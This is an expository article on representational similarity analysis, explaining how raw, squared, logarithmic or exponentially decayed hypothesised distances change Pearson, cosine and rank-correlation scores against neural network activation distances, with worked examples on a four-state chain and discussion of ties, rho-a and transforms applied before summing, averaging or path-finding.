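# Raw, squared, logarithmic or exponentially decayed: transforming hypothesised distances before comparing them with a neural network's activations

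## Hypothesised distances, activation distances and the statistics that compare them

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for testing ideas about how a brain or an artificial neural network organises information. A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A theory about the inputs usually implies that some of these points are close together and others far apart. RSA measures how well the implied distances agree with the distances in the network.

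The method comes from neuroscience. Comparing a computational model with a brain recording unit by unit requires knowing which model unit corresponds to which recording channel, and researchers usually don't know this. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced the method in *Representational similarity analysis* to avoid this matching. It converts both the model's activations and the brain recording into tables of distances, with one row and one column per stimulus, which can be compared directly.

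One side of the comparison can also come from a theory. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), which follows a language model's word representations through training, calls this variant "hypothesis-driven" RSA. If the theory puts two states three steps apart, the table entry can be 3, 9, the logarithm of 3, or a similarity that decays exponentially with the number of steps. The first three options rank the pairs of states in the same order, and the fourth reverses it. The theory seldom determines which option is right. Whether the choice affects the result depends on the statistic used for the comparison.

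### From a formal model to hypothesised distances

A formal model here is an explicit mathematical description of some domain, and its elements are called states. It is separate from the language model, which is the network under study. The hypothesised distance d between two states is the dissimilarity the formal model predicts.

In a graph, d is normally the number of edges on the shortest path between two states. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, devised a task that makes such distances testable. They assign familiar words at random to the nodes of a graph, such as a square grid or a ring, and then show a language model a sequence of words that follows the edges. The words' ordinary meanings do not reveal which ones are neighbours, so any trace of the graph in the activations must come from the sequence. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026)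 used the same task in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, with grids and lines of 16 or 25 states. Their hypothesised distance is the Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal steps plus vertical steps, which equals the length of the shortest path on a grid without diagonal edges.

A parse tree works the same way. In a dependency analysis of "The old dog barked", edges join "dog" to "barked", "The" and "old". So "old" is one edge from "dog" and two edges from both "barked" and "The". Because "The" and "old" are next to each other in the sentence, the distance predicted from the tree differs from the one predicted from word order alone.

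On a number line, the natural candidate for the hypothesised distance is the absolute difference, so 3 and 10 are 7 apart. Cacioli (2026) tested this distance against others in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, using 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000.

### From activations to measured distances

The activation distance D is the dissimilarity between the network's activation vectors for the same two states. Measuring it requires one vector per state, but a state generally occurs more than once, so its vectors have to be combined. Lepori and colleagues average each word's vectors over a sliding window of 50 tokens in the sequence. Cacioli puts each number into five carrier sentences and averages over those. Both do this separately for each layer they examine, so a single hypothesis is compared with many sets of activation distances.

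Three distance measures are common. For two vectors x and y:

- Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)².
- Squared Euclidean distance is the same sum without the root, Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)².
- Cosine distance is 1 − (x · y)/(|x||y|), one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

For x = (3, 0) and y = (3, 4), the Euclidean distance is 4, the squared distance is 16, and the cosine distance is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. Doubling y to (6, 8) raises the Euclidean distance to about 8.5 but leaves the cosine distance at 0.4, because the direction of y has not changed. Euclidean and cosine distance can therefore rank two pairs differently. Euclidean and squared Euclidean distance always rank pairs in the same order, though they differ in how much further apart they place one pair than another.

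*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) uses the squared distance, divided by the number of measurement channels so that brain regions of different sizes can be compared. Lepori and colleagues use the unsquared distance, and Cacioli reports both cosine and Euclidean distances. Researchers therefore choose a transform for the measured distances too, even when they think they are only picking a distance function.

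### Two tables, two lists

The distances between all pairs of states form a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Its diagonal is zero, and it is symmetric because the distance from s to t equals the distance from t to s, so the values above the diagonal contain all the information. For n states there are n(n − 1)/2 of these values, which gives 120 for a line of 16 states, 300 for a 5-by-5 grid and 325 for Cacioli's 26 numbers. The researcher lists them in the same order of pairs for both matrices, one of hypothesised distances and one of activation distances, and compares the two lists.

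(Why "dissimilarity" and not simply "distance"? Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that some estimators, built to cancel the upward bias that measurement noise causes, can return negative values. No true distance is negative.)

Schütt and colleagues divide RSA into three steps. The researcher estimates the measured dissimilarity matrix, scores each hypothesis by how well its matrix predicts the measured one, and tests whether the scores, or the differences between them, could be due to chance. The last step needs care because the entries of a dissimilarity matrix are not independent. Moving one point changes its distance to every other point. Cacioli uses a Mantel test, which shuffles the state labels (here 10,000 times) and recomputes the score after each shuffle, so that entries that share a state move together.

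The transform matters in the second step.

### The comparison statistics

A formal model gives distances in steps or edges, but activation distances have no such unit, and nobody expects one step in a graph to equal 1.0 in activation space. Subtracting one list of distances from the other is therefore not a meaningful comparison. Diedrichsen and colleagues make the same point about brain data, where dissimilarity estimates typically lack units, so a model can predict their ratios or ranks but not their values. A comparison statistic has to be insensitive to some differences between the lists, and the usual statistics vary in how insensitive they are.

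The hypothesised and measured distances for the k-th pair of states are dₖ and Dₖ, and each list has length m = n(n − 1)/2.

**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points (dₖ, Dₖ) follow a straight line:

r = Σ(dₖ − mean d)(Dₖ − mean D) / √[Σ(dₖ − mean d)² × Σ(Dₖ − mean D)²]

It runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever its slope.

**Linear regression with an intercept** fits that line explicitly:

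Dₖ = a + b·dₖ + errorₖ

The fit minimises the sum of squared errors over a and b. The slope b is the extra activation distance per unit of hypothesised distance, and the intercept a lets the line cross the vertical axis somewhere other than zero. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in D that the line accounts for. With a single predictor, R² is the square of r, so regression and Pearson correlation rank competing hypotheses identically as long as the slopes are positive.

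**Spearman's rho** discards the values and keeps their ranks. The researcher replaces each value by its position in the sorted list and computes the Pearson correlation of the positions:

ρ = r(rank of d, rank of D)

Tied values each get the average of the positions they occupy, so three values tied for first, second and third place all get rank 2. Textbooks also give a shortcut formula, 1 − 6Σδₖ²/(m³ − m), where δₖ is the difference between the two ranks of pair k. It holds only when neither list contains ties, so it is unsuitable for most graphs. For example, the 300 pairs of nodes in a 5-by-5 grid have only eight different distances.

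**Kendall's tau** reaches a similar end by counting. It takes two entries of the list at a time, that is, two pairs of states, and asks which pair lies further apart. If both lists give the same answer, the comparison is concordant; if they give opposite answers, it is discordant. In its simplest form, tau-a:

τₐ = (concordant − discordant) / (m(m − 1)/2)

A pair tied in either list counts as neither consistently nor inconsistently ordered. (A variant called tau-b uses a smaller denominator to allow for ties.) Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe tau-a as the proportion of consistently ordered pairs. This is nearly right, but it leaves out the subtraction of inconsistently ordered pairs, without which two lists in exactly opposite order would score 0 instead of −1. They also warn that tau-a is slow to compute, since the 325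 distances among just 26 numbers already require 52,650 comparisons.

Kernel methods, chiefly centred kernel alignment, turn both tables into similarities that behave like inner products, then measure the angle between the two resulting tables.

Published work has not settled on one statistic. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which compares language models' hidden states with their word-association behaviour, uses Pearson correlation on the entries above the diagonal. Cacioli reports Spearman correlations alongside regressions. In *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 ways to compare representations, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) describe RSA as requiring a choice of two functions, an inner one that compares activation vectors and an outer one that compares the resulting lists. They use Pearson correlation for the inner function and Spearman for the outer, so a report that mentions only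 "Pearson" could be referring to either function. Lepori and colleagues define their score only as "Corr" between the two sets of distances, which could mean Pearson or Spearman.

Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation by default, because a straight-line relation between a model's distances and measured ones is a strong assumption that a researcher can rarely defend. They worry partly that brain scanners may distort the underlying geometry in a nonlinear way. That concern doesn't apply to activations read directly out of a neural network, but a researcher still has to explain why a hypothesis about steps in a graph should predict activation distances in strict proportion to the steps. Diedrichsen and colleagues instead base the choice of statistic on the hypothesis, using rank correlation if it predicts only an order and Pearson correlation if it also predicts the sizes of the differences.

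### Four versions of one hypothesis

A strictly monotone transform is a function applied to every distance in a list that preserves their order and keeps different values different. If one pair of states was further apart than another before the transform, it still is afterwards, though the difference between the two distances may change.

Of the four versions, the raw distance d is the untransformed one. Squaring, d², stretches the gaps between large distances but preserves the order of the distances because none are negative. The logarithm, log d, compresses those gaps. It requires d to be greater than zero, but the zeros on the diagonal are not a problem because the lists exclude them.

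The fourth version, exp(−d/l), equals 1 when d is 0 and falls towards 0 as d grows. It is the only version with a constant to choose, the length scale l. Each additional l units of distance reduce the value to about 37% of what it was. Larger distances give smaller values, so the order is exactly reversed and the result is a table of similarities. To compare it with activation distances, a researcher has to either reverse the order again, for instance by taking 1 − exp(−d/l), or expect a negative correlation where the other versions give a positive one.

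### The chain example

A small example shows what these choices do. Four states, s0 to s3, form a chain, and the hypothesised distance between two states is the number of steps between them. The six pairs therefore have hypothesised distances 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Suppose the corresponding activation distances are 1, 1, 1, 1.7, 1.7 and 1.95. These numbers are invented, but four points along a bent and slightly twisted path can have exactly these Euclidean distances.

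| Pairs | d | d² | log d | exp(−d/l), with l = 1 | Activation distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0–s1, s1–s2, s2–s3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 1 |
| s0–s2, s1–s3 | 2 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| s0–s3 | 3 | 9 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.95 |

The activation distance D always increases with the number of steps, but going from one step to two adds 0.7, while going from two to three adds only 0.25. Over the same steps, the raw hypothesis has equal increments, the squared one has growing increments, and the logarithmic one has shrinking increments. A researcher who enters the raw steps and gets an imperfect score could conclude that the network represents the chain imperfectly. But the network may represent the chain perfectly well, and the score may be imperfect because of the scale the researcher chose for the hypothesis. The researcher therefore has to decide which version of the hypothesis to compare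 with the last column.

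## What each statistic ignores: scale, affine change or everything but order

Before measuring any network, a researcher can work out how much the choice of transform matters, because each comparison statistic stays the same under a known family of transforms. With a transform outside that family, the score depends partly on the researcher's choice.

### One formula, prepared three ways

For two lists u and v of the same length, the cosine similarity is

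cos(u, v) = Σuₖvₖ / √(Σuₖ² × Σvₖ²)

Cosine similarity is applied here to lists of distances, with one distance per pair of states, using the same formula as for the cosine distance between activation vectors. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) notes that Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity computed after subtracting each list's mean. Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Subtracting the mean discards some information about the distances, and ranking them discards more.

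Multiplying every hypothesised distance by a positive constant c makes both the numerator and the denominator of the cosine c times larger, so the cosine stays the same. Adding a constant to every distance changes the cosine, because nothing in the formula removes the constant.

Pearson correlation does remove an added constant. If every d becomes a + b·d, with b positive, the mean becomes a + b·(mean d), so each deviation from the mean becomes b·(d − mean d). This no longer contains a, and b cancels just as c did. If b is negative, the correlation keeps its size and changes sign.

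The R² of a linear regression with an intercept also stays the same when a + b·d replaces d. Any straight line in a + b·d is also a straight line in d, so the two regressions have the same possible fitted values and the best fit leaves the same errors. If the researcher instead forces the line through zero and also measures the fit from zero, R² is the square of the cosine, and adding a constant to the distances can change it.

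Any non-affine transform of the hypothesised distances d can change their Pearson correlation with the activation distances. Suppose a function f left the correlation unchanged for every possible set of activation distances. Then it would also do so when the activation distances equal d. The correlation of d with itself is 1, so the correlation of f(d) with d would also have to be 1, which happens only if the points (d, f(d)) lie on a rising straight line.

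A strictly increasing transform of the distances doesn't change the rank correlations. Spearman's rho depends only on the distances' ranks, and each rank depends only on how many distances in the list are smaller and how many are equal. The transform changes neither number, so rho stays the same. Kendall's tau depends only on which distance in each pair is larger, which the transform also leaves unchanged.

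A strictly decreasing transform such as exp(−d/l) turns rank R into m + 1 − R, where m is the length of the list. This is an affine change with a slope of −1, so rho keeps its size but changes sign. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proves a related result for applying the same transform to both dissimilarity matrices. A decreasing transform then reverses both sets of ranks, so rho keeps its sign too. A researcher testing a formal model usually transforms only the hypothesised distances, so the sign flips.

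### Ratio, interval and ordinal predictions

These invariances also describe what a hypothesis must predict correctly. Diedrichsen and colleagues treat a prediction of order as ordinal and a prediction of relative sizes as interval. They add a third kind, the ratio prediction, and use cosine similarity for it.

| Statistic | Changes to d that leave the score alone | What the hypothesis predicts | Example from the chain |
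|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Multiplying by a positive constant | Ratios of distances | Two steps are twice as far as one |
| Pearson correlation, regression R² | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant | Relative sizes of the gaps between distances | The second step adds as much distance as the third |
| Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau | Any strictly increasing transform | Order of distances | Two steps are further than one |

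Schütt and colleagues add a stricter statistic, the mean squared error between the two matrices. It requires the model to predict the absolute size of every distance, which a count of steps cannot do.

A network can satisfy an interval prediction perfectly even if its distances barely differ. Suppose it places the four states of the chain at distances of 1, 1.01 and 1.02 for one, two and three steps. Its Pearson correlation with the raw steps is exactly 1, because 1, 1.01 and 1.02 are an affine transform of 1, 2 and 3, yet hardly anyone would say that this network lays the states out in a line. The cosine similarity is 0.916, so it does reflect the difference. Schütt and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which reversing the sign of every dissimilarity and adding a large enough constant produces a legitimate dissimilarity matrix that correlates at −1 with the original.

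Diedrichsen and colleagues give a practical reason to ignore an additive constant. Noise in the measured vectors raises their squared distances on average, even between two states whose true vectors are identical. If every state is equally noisy and the errors are independent, the increase is the same for every pair and Pearson correlation removes it. Activations have no scanner noise, but a state's vector is often an average over a limited number of contexts, and the variation left in that average has the same effect. The argument applies to squared distances. After taking square roots, the increase is no longer the same for every pair, although the order of the expected squared distances stays the same.

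The constant also has to be the same for all pairs. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no real structure and gave neighbouring conditions slightly correlated noise (r = 0.15). When they compared two models using Pearson correlation, the same model fitted better in 76.8% of the simulations, whereas an unbiased method would have favoured it in half. A similar bias could arise in a network if states that occur close together in the input share part of their context, which would make them look closer than they are.

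### The chain example, scored

The six activation distances in the chain example are 1, 1, 1, 1.7, 1.7 and 1.95. The products of the raw steps' and activation distances' deviations from their respective means sum to 1.733. The squared deviations sum to 3.333 for the steps and 0.962 for the activation distances. The Pearson correlation is therefore 1.733 / √(3.333 × 0.962) = 0.968.

The table gives the same calculation for the other versions and for a rival hypothesis, "neighbours or not", under which the network only distinguishes adjacent from non-adjacent states. That hypothesis predicts 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1.

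| Hypothesis | Values at one, two and three steps | Second gap divided by first | Pearson with D | Spearman with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, d² | 1, 4, 9 | 1.67 | 0.917 | 1 |
| Raw, d | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.968 | 1 |
| Neighbours or not | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.978 | 0.949 |
| Logarithm, log d | 0, 0.69, 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.994 | 1 |
| Exponential, exp(−d) | 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 | 0.37 | −1.000 | −1 |

The middle column explains the Pearson scores. Three distance levels have two gaps between them, and because Pearson correlation ignores scale and offset, its strength depends only on the ratio of those gaps. In the activation distances the ratio is 0.25 / 0.7, or 0.36. The further a hypothesis's ratio is from 0.36, the weaker its correlation. The exponential version almost matches the activation ratio, and its correlation of −0.99998 rounds to −1. This is not evidence for exponential decay in real networks,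 since the activation distances are invented.

With Pearson correlation, the rival hypothesis, "neighbours or not", scores higher than the raw steps but lower than their logarithm. A researcher who enters the raw steps therefore reports that the network distinguishes neighbours from non-neighbours but doesn't track distance along the chain, while one who takes logarithms first reports that the same network does track it. With Spearman's rho, the graded hypothesis scores 1 and the rival 0.949 whichever increasing version of the steps they use, because the network places s0 and s3 further apart than states two steps apart.

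Cosine similarity reverses the Pearson result, at 0.987 for the raw steps and only 0.861 for their logarithm. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the log version predicts that neighbouring states coincide, but in the network they are a full unit apart. Pearson correlation misses this error because it ignores constant offsets. Anyone who proposes log d as a hypothesis therefore assumes that its zero has no meaning.

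### Why two-valued hypotheses are immune

The rival has only one Pearson score to report. Let a hypothesis take just two values, u and v, and let f be any strictly monotone transform. Set

b = (f(v) − f(u)) / (v − u) and a = f(u) − b·u

If a hypothesis takes only two values, u and v, then for any strictly monotone transform f there are constants a and b such that a + b·u = f(u) and a + b·v = f(v). The transform is therefore affine on those values and cannot change the size of the Pearson correlation. This applies to any hypothesis of the form "same category or different category". It also applies to "neighbours or not", which scores 0.978 in any coding that predicts larger distances for non-neighbours.

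With three values the argument fails, because a line through two points need not pass through the third. Each distance level beyond the second adds a gap whose relative size the transform can change. The chain therefore has one independent ratio of gap sizes, and the 5-by-5 grid, with eight different distances, has six.

This makes some common comparisons lopsided. A graded hypothesis tested against a categorical one can score anywhere from 0.917 to 1.000 in the chain example, depending on the transform, while its opponent stays at 0.978. If the researcher tries several transforms and reports the best, only the graded hypothesis benefits. (A transform fitted to the data benefits it further.)

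Unlike Pearson correlation, cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to the hypothesised distances. Coding neighbours as 0 and all other pairs as 1 gives a cosine of 0.871 with the activation distances, while coding them as 1 and 2 gives 0.997. The first coding predicts that neighbours occupy the same point, and the second that they are half as far apart as other pairs. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated this kind of case with two models that had the same categories but different ratios of within-category to between-category distance. Pearson correlation identified the correct model half the time, which is chance. Cosine similarity could separate the models, provided the distance estimates were free of the upward bias from noise.

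### What a researcher gives up by using only the order

Nili and colleagues default to rank correlation partly because a brain scanner may distort the geometry it records. In a neural network, the choice of distance function can have the same effect. If all activation vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two of them equals twice their cosine distance. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance then squares the measured distances and halves the results. This preserves their ranks but generally changes their Pearson correlation with a graded hypothesis.

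Some work on neural networks also assumes only an order. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, computes RSA with Spearman's rho and explains that two representations count as similar when they rank pairs of points in the same order.

Spearman correlation ignores the sizes of the differences between distances. A network that lays out the chain as a straight line, with distances 1, 2 and 3, gets a score of 1, and so does the bent one with distances 1, 1.7 and 1.95. Rank correlation with the number of steps cannot show whether a network compresses long distances, because every strictly increasing transform of the steps gets the same score.

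The same trade-off arises in multidimensional scaling, which psychologists use to turn dissimilarity ratings into points in a space. The metric variant aims to preserve the ratings up to a linear relation, while the nonmetric variant aims to preserve only their order. *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019), which evaluates both, predicts no notable difference between them on Spearman's rho, but a linear relation, which Pearson correlation measures, only for the metric variant.

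Rank correlation may also reduce statistical power. Diedrichsen and colleagues warn that it can be less able to tell models apart. Schütt and colleagues tested this by simulating brain recordings from the layers of an image-recognition network, with 10 subjects and 40 images, and measuring how reliably each statistic separated the layers. The rank correlations did as well as Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, or better. The setting should have suited Pearson correlation fairly well, because the candidate matrices came from the same network as the simulated data, with corrections for the simulated measurement. On this evidence, the loss of power is small.

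Whitened versions of Pearson correlation and cosine similarity did better than all of these. Whitening accounts for correlated errors between distances that share a state, but the scores can still change with the transform. The whitened Pearson correlation still starts by subtracting the means, so only affine changes leave it unaffected. A researcher who wants the extra power has to justify the spacing of the hypothesised distances.

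### When the choice hardly shows

In some studies, the choice of statistic makes almost no difference. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) uses brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes to compare dissimilarity matrices between people, and between brain regions and neural networks. The main analysis used Pearson correlation. Repeating it with Spearman's rho produced a map of scores across brain regions that correlated at 0.99 with the original map.

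This result does not show that the transform of a hypothesis is equally harmless. The figure of 0.99 measures how well the two statistics agree on which regions score high and which score low, so Spearman scores could all be somewhat lower than Pearson scores without reducing it. More importantly, both matrices in each comparison were measured, and both used the same distance, one minus the correlation between two activity patterns. If that distance function stretches or compresses large dissimilarities, it does so in both matrices, and the relation between them can stay close to a straight line. A count of steps in a graph is not stretched or compressed by that function.

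The distribution of the values probably matters as well. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016) reports that when two variables are jointly normal, the population values of the two coefficients differ by at most 0.018. The difference is largest when Pearson's coefficient is 0.594 and Spearman's is 0.576. Noisy distances among many images are likely to be closer to normally distributed than the distances in a small graph, which take only a few whole-number values.

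In the normal case, Spearman's rho is slightly lower than Pearson's r when the correlation is positive. If rho is clearly higher, as in the chain example, the relation may be monotone but curved. Outliers can produce the same gap, because one extreme value can change r a lot but can only take the highest or lowest rank when rho is computed. A scatter plot of D against d will usually show which is the cause.

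A transform can also have little effect on a Pearson correlation when the hypothesised distances span a narrow range, since a smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch. For equal numbers of pairs at distances 10, 11 and 12, the raw distances and their logarithms correlate at 0.9997. Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two centred lists, so the angle here is about 1.5 degrees. Replacing the raw distances with their logarithms can therefore change the angle to the activation distances by at most about 1.5 degrees. If the correlation is 0.50 with raw distances, it must be between about 0.48 and 0.52 with their logarithms.

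The chain's distances run from 1 to 3, a much wider range in proportion. Its raw and log versions correlate at 0.989, an angle of 8.5 degrees, enough to take the score from 0.968 to 0.994. The same angle matters more when the fit is poor, because a cosine changes fastest when its value is near zero. With other activation distances, a raw score of 0 could become a log score anywhere from -0.15 to 0.15.

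## Where the guarantee for rank correlation stops

A transform leaves a rank correlation unchanged if it applies the same strictly monotone function to every entry in a finished list of distances. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity methods in neuroscience, describes RSA scored with Spearman's rho as sensitive only to ordinal structure. This is true of the comparison, but not of the steps that produce the distances. A hypothesised distance may be a sum, an average or the length of a path, and transforming the values that are combined to produce it can change which of two pairs of states is further apart.

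A researcher can easily break the second condition by accident, for example by pooling parse-tree distances from several sentences and dividing each distance by the length of its sentence. Two words three edges apart in a ten-word sentence then get 0.3, and two words two edges apart in a five-word sentence get 0.4. Dividing preserves the order within each sentence, but the divisors differ, so the two pairs swap places in the pooled ranking.

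### Transforms that merge distances

A cap replaces every distance above some limit with the limit itself. Capping the chain's distances at 2 turns 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. This is the "neighbours or not" hypothesis with different numbers, so Spearman's rho with the original activation distances falls from 1 to 0.949. Researchers know when they have set a cap, and some set one because they consider differences among large distances uninformative.

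Rounding can turn different distances into ties without anyone noticing. In exact arithmetic exp(−d/l) is strictly decreasing, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision. The result becomes exactly 0 once d exceeds about 745 length scales in standard 64-bit arithmetic, or about 104 in 32-bit. The reversed version, 1 − exp(−d/l), rounds to exactly 1 much sooner, beyond about 37 length scales in 64-bit arithmetic and 17 in 32-bit, because stored numbers are spaced more widely near 1 than near 0. For numbers between 1 and 1,000 with l = 1, all pairs more than 37 apart would therefore tie in 64-bit arithmetic. Ranking the untransformed d avoids this and gives the ranks that exact arithmetic would have given.

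Floating-point rounding error can also split ties. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so two equally long routes through a graph can get different ranks. Rounding the distances to a few decimals before ranking them prevents this.

### Why a coarser hypothesis can beat the true one

Hypotheses about graphs contain many tied distances even without a cap, whereas measured distances almost never tie exactly. The rank statistics differ in how they handle ties.

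Suppose a network represents the chain, but the measurements are noisy. The three neighbouring pairs have activation distances of 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05, the two-step pairs 1.70 and 1.80, and the three-step pair 1.75. The table compares the scores of two hypotheses, the number of steps (the true one here) and "neighbours or not". It includes rho-a, a variant of Spearman's rho that Schütt and colleagues recommend.

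| Statistic | Number of steps | Neighbours or not |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.833 | 0.878 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.701 | 0.775 |
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Rho-a | 0.771 | 0.771 |

Six distances allow 15 comparisons. Both hypotheses correctly predict the nine comparisons between a neighbouring pair and a more distant one. The number of steps also predicts that the three-step pair is farther apart than each of the two-step pairs, which is right in one case and wrong in the other. Tau-a is therefore the same for both hypotheses, (10 − 1)/15 for the steps and 9/15 for the rival. Tau-b has the same numerators but reduces the denominator for each tie, to √(11 × 15) for the steps and √(9 × 15) for the rival. The rival therefore gets a higher tau-b because it makes fewer predictions.

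Spearman's rho has the same bias, because giving tied values their average rank reduces the spread of the ranks. The numerator is 13.5 for both hypotheses, but rho divides by the square root of the sum of the ranks' squared deviations. That sum is 15 for the steps and 13.5 for the rival, so the rival's rho is higher.

Rho-a is the average value Spearman's rho would take if the researcher broke every tie at random. There is no need to do the random draws, because Schütt and colleagues derive a direct formula:

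ρₐ = 12 Σ R(dₖ)R(Dₖ) / (m³ − m) − 3(m + 1)/(m − 1)

R is the rank of a distance, with tied distances given their average rank, and m is the number of distances. Ties do not affect the denominator. In the example, the rank products sum to 87 for both hypotheses, so both have a rank correlation of 0.771.

If noise put the three longer distances in a random order, the number of steps would average 0.833 on Spearman's rho, while the rival would always score 0.878. Both would average 0.771 on rho-a. Spearman's rho therefore penalises a hypothesis for fine distinctions that are right only as often as chance. A true hypothesis can lose if its fine distinctions are only slightly better than chance in the noisy data.

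Nili and colleagues show the same problem in a larger simulation, with 92 stimuli and 12 simulated subjects. With tau-a, the model that generated the data scored significantly higher than every other candidate. With Spearman's rho, it scored significantly lower than two categorical models, which predict only a few different distances. Switching to Pearson correlation doesn't reliably help, because it can also prefer a model that predicts ties for the difficult comparisons, as Kriegeskorte warns in the lecture slides *Advanced topics in RSA*. In the noisy chain, the Pearson correlation is 0.891 for the number of steps and 0.996 for "neighbours or not".

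Nili and colleagues recommend tau-a when some of the hypotheses being compared predict ties and others are more detailed, and point out that Matlab's Kendall function computes tau-b instead. Schütt and colleagues prefer rho-a because it is faster. Rho-a also makes it easy to estimate the highest average score that any hypothesis could reach on several measured matrices, for instance one per training run of a network, because the best-scoring matrix is the average of the ranked matrices. Finding the best-scoring matrix for tau-a is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large matrices.

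In one set of simulations of network layers, rank statistics with and without tie corrections performed about equally well. But distances in those layers rarely tie, so the result does not cover comparisons between a graph hypothesis and a categorical one, where ties are common.

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses Spearman's rho with average ranks. Its matrices hold continuous measured distances, so ties should have little effect. The same procedure is riskier when one matrix contains whole numbers of steps, because ties are then more common.

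With tau-a and rho-a, a hypothesis that predicts tied distances cannot score 1 when the measured distances have no ties. On a 5-by-5 grid, a hypothesis based on the number of steps between positions can score at most 0.828 on tau-a and 0.966 on rho-a. One that only distinguishes neighbours from non-neighbours can score at most 0.232 and 0.347, because it doesn't predict which distance is larger in most comparisons. A tau-a of 0.2 would therefore be poor for the first hypothesis but close to the maximum for the second, so researchers should report the maximum alongside the score.

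### Transforming before adding

Some hypotheses add two kinds of distance, as Manhattan distance adds the column and row distances between two states on a grid. Suppose the states in pair P are three columns apart in the same row, and the states in pair Q are two columns and two rows apart. The components are then (3, 0) for P and (2, 2) for Q.

| | Pair P | Pair Q | Further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
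| Add the components | 3 | 4 | Q |
| Add, then square the total | 9 | 16 | Q |
| Square each component, then add | 9 | 8 | P |

Squaring the total distance doesn't change the rank order, because the squaring happens after the components have been added. Squaring the components before adding them gives the squared straight-line distance, which is a different hypothesis about the grid. Both versions can be called "squared distance", but they give different values of Spearman's rho.

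Sometimes the component distances should be squared before they are added. If a network encodes rows and columns in separate, perpendicular directions, their squared Euclidean distances add up to the squared distance for both together. Kriegeskorte derives the same result for any number of features, each with its own weight. Separate encoding therefore implies a sum of squared distances, but a sum of unsquared distances needs another justification.

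With exponential decay, multiplying the two similarities preserves the order of the raw sums, because exp(−a/l) × exp(−b/l) = exp(−(a + b)/l). Adding them can change the order. For example, a pair with distance components (4, 0) has a larger raw sum than a pair with (1.5, 1.5), 4 against 3. But with l = 1, the first pair's similarities add up to 1.02 and the second's to 0.45, so the first pair looks closer.

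Even a change of unit can change the order of summed distances. Measuring the vertical component in units four times as large turns Q from (2, 2) into (2, 0.5), so its total falls from 4 to 2.5, below P's 3. Multiplying a component by a positive constant preserves the ranking when that component is the whole hypothesis, but in a sum it changes the component's weight. Dividing each component by its standard deviation is also a choice of weights, and those weights depend on which states the researcher included.

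(A related mistake is to confuse transforming a distance with transforming the quantity behind it, such as taking the logarithms of two numbers before subtracting them.)

### Transforming before averaging

Averages have the same problem. Suppose one pair of states has distances 1 and 5 in two contexts and another has 3.5 in both. The averages are 3 and 3.5, so the second pair is further apart. If the researcher squares the distances before averaging, the averages become 13 and 12.25, and the first pair is further apart.

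Euclidean and squared Euclidean distances between activations can rank pairs differently once they are averaged over several contexts or training runs. Two researchers who both report Spearman's rho on averaged distances may therefore get different results just because one squared the distances before averaging.

*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) gives first-order stochastic dominance as the exact condition for two averages to keep their order under every increasing transform. It studies survey answers, where the numbers assigned to "not too happy" and "very happy" are arbitrary apart from their order. When two pairs have equal numbers of contexts, a researcher can check the condition by sorting each pair's distances from smallest to largest and comparing them position by position. One pair's distances must be at least as large in every position and larger in at least one. The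 distances (1, 5) and (3.5, 3.5) fail this test because 1 is below 3.5 and 5 is above it. The distances (2, 6) dominate (1, 5), so no strictly increasing transform can reverse the order of their averages.

In *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, Marichal and Mesiar (2009) survey alternatives to the mean for values when only their order matters. They rule out the arithmetic mean but allow the minimum, the maximum, the median and any other value picked by its position in the sorted list. With an odd number of contexts, the median of the squared distances is the square of the median distance. With an even number, this can fail because the usual median averages the two middle values. Always taking the lower of the two, or always the upper, avoids the problem.

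Another option is to compute a rank correlation for each context separately and then average the correlations. A strictly increasing transform of the distances doesn't change any of these correlations, so it can't change their average. The average correlation measures how well the hypothesis fits a typical context, which is slightly different from how well it fits the average geometry.

### Transforming before finding the shortest path

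When edges have different lengths, transforming each edge can change which route is shortest, as well as its length. Suppose states A and B share an edge of length 3 and are also connected through C by two edges of length 2. The direct edge is shorter, 3 against 4. After squaring each edge, the route through C is shorter, 8 against 9. Now add states E and F, connected only by an edge of length 2.9. A and B are originally further apart than E and F, 3 against 2.9. After squaring, A and B are closer together than E and F, 8 against 8.41.

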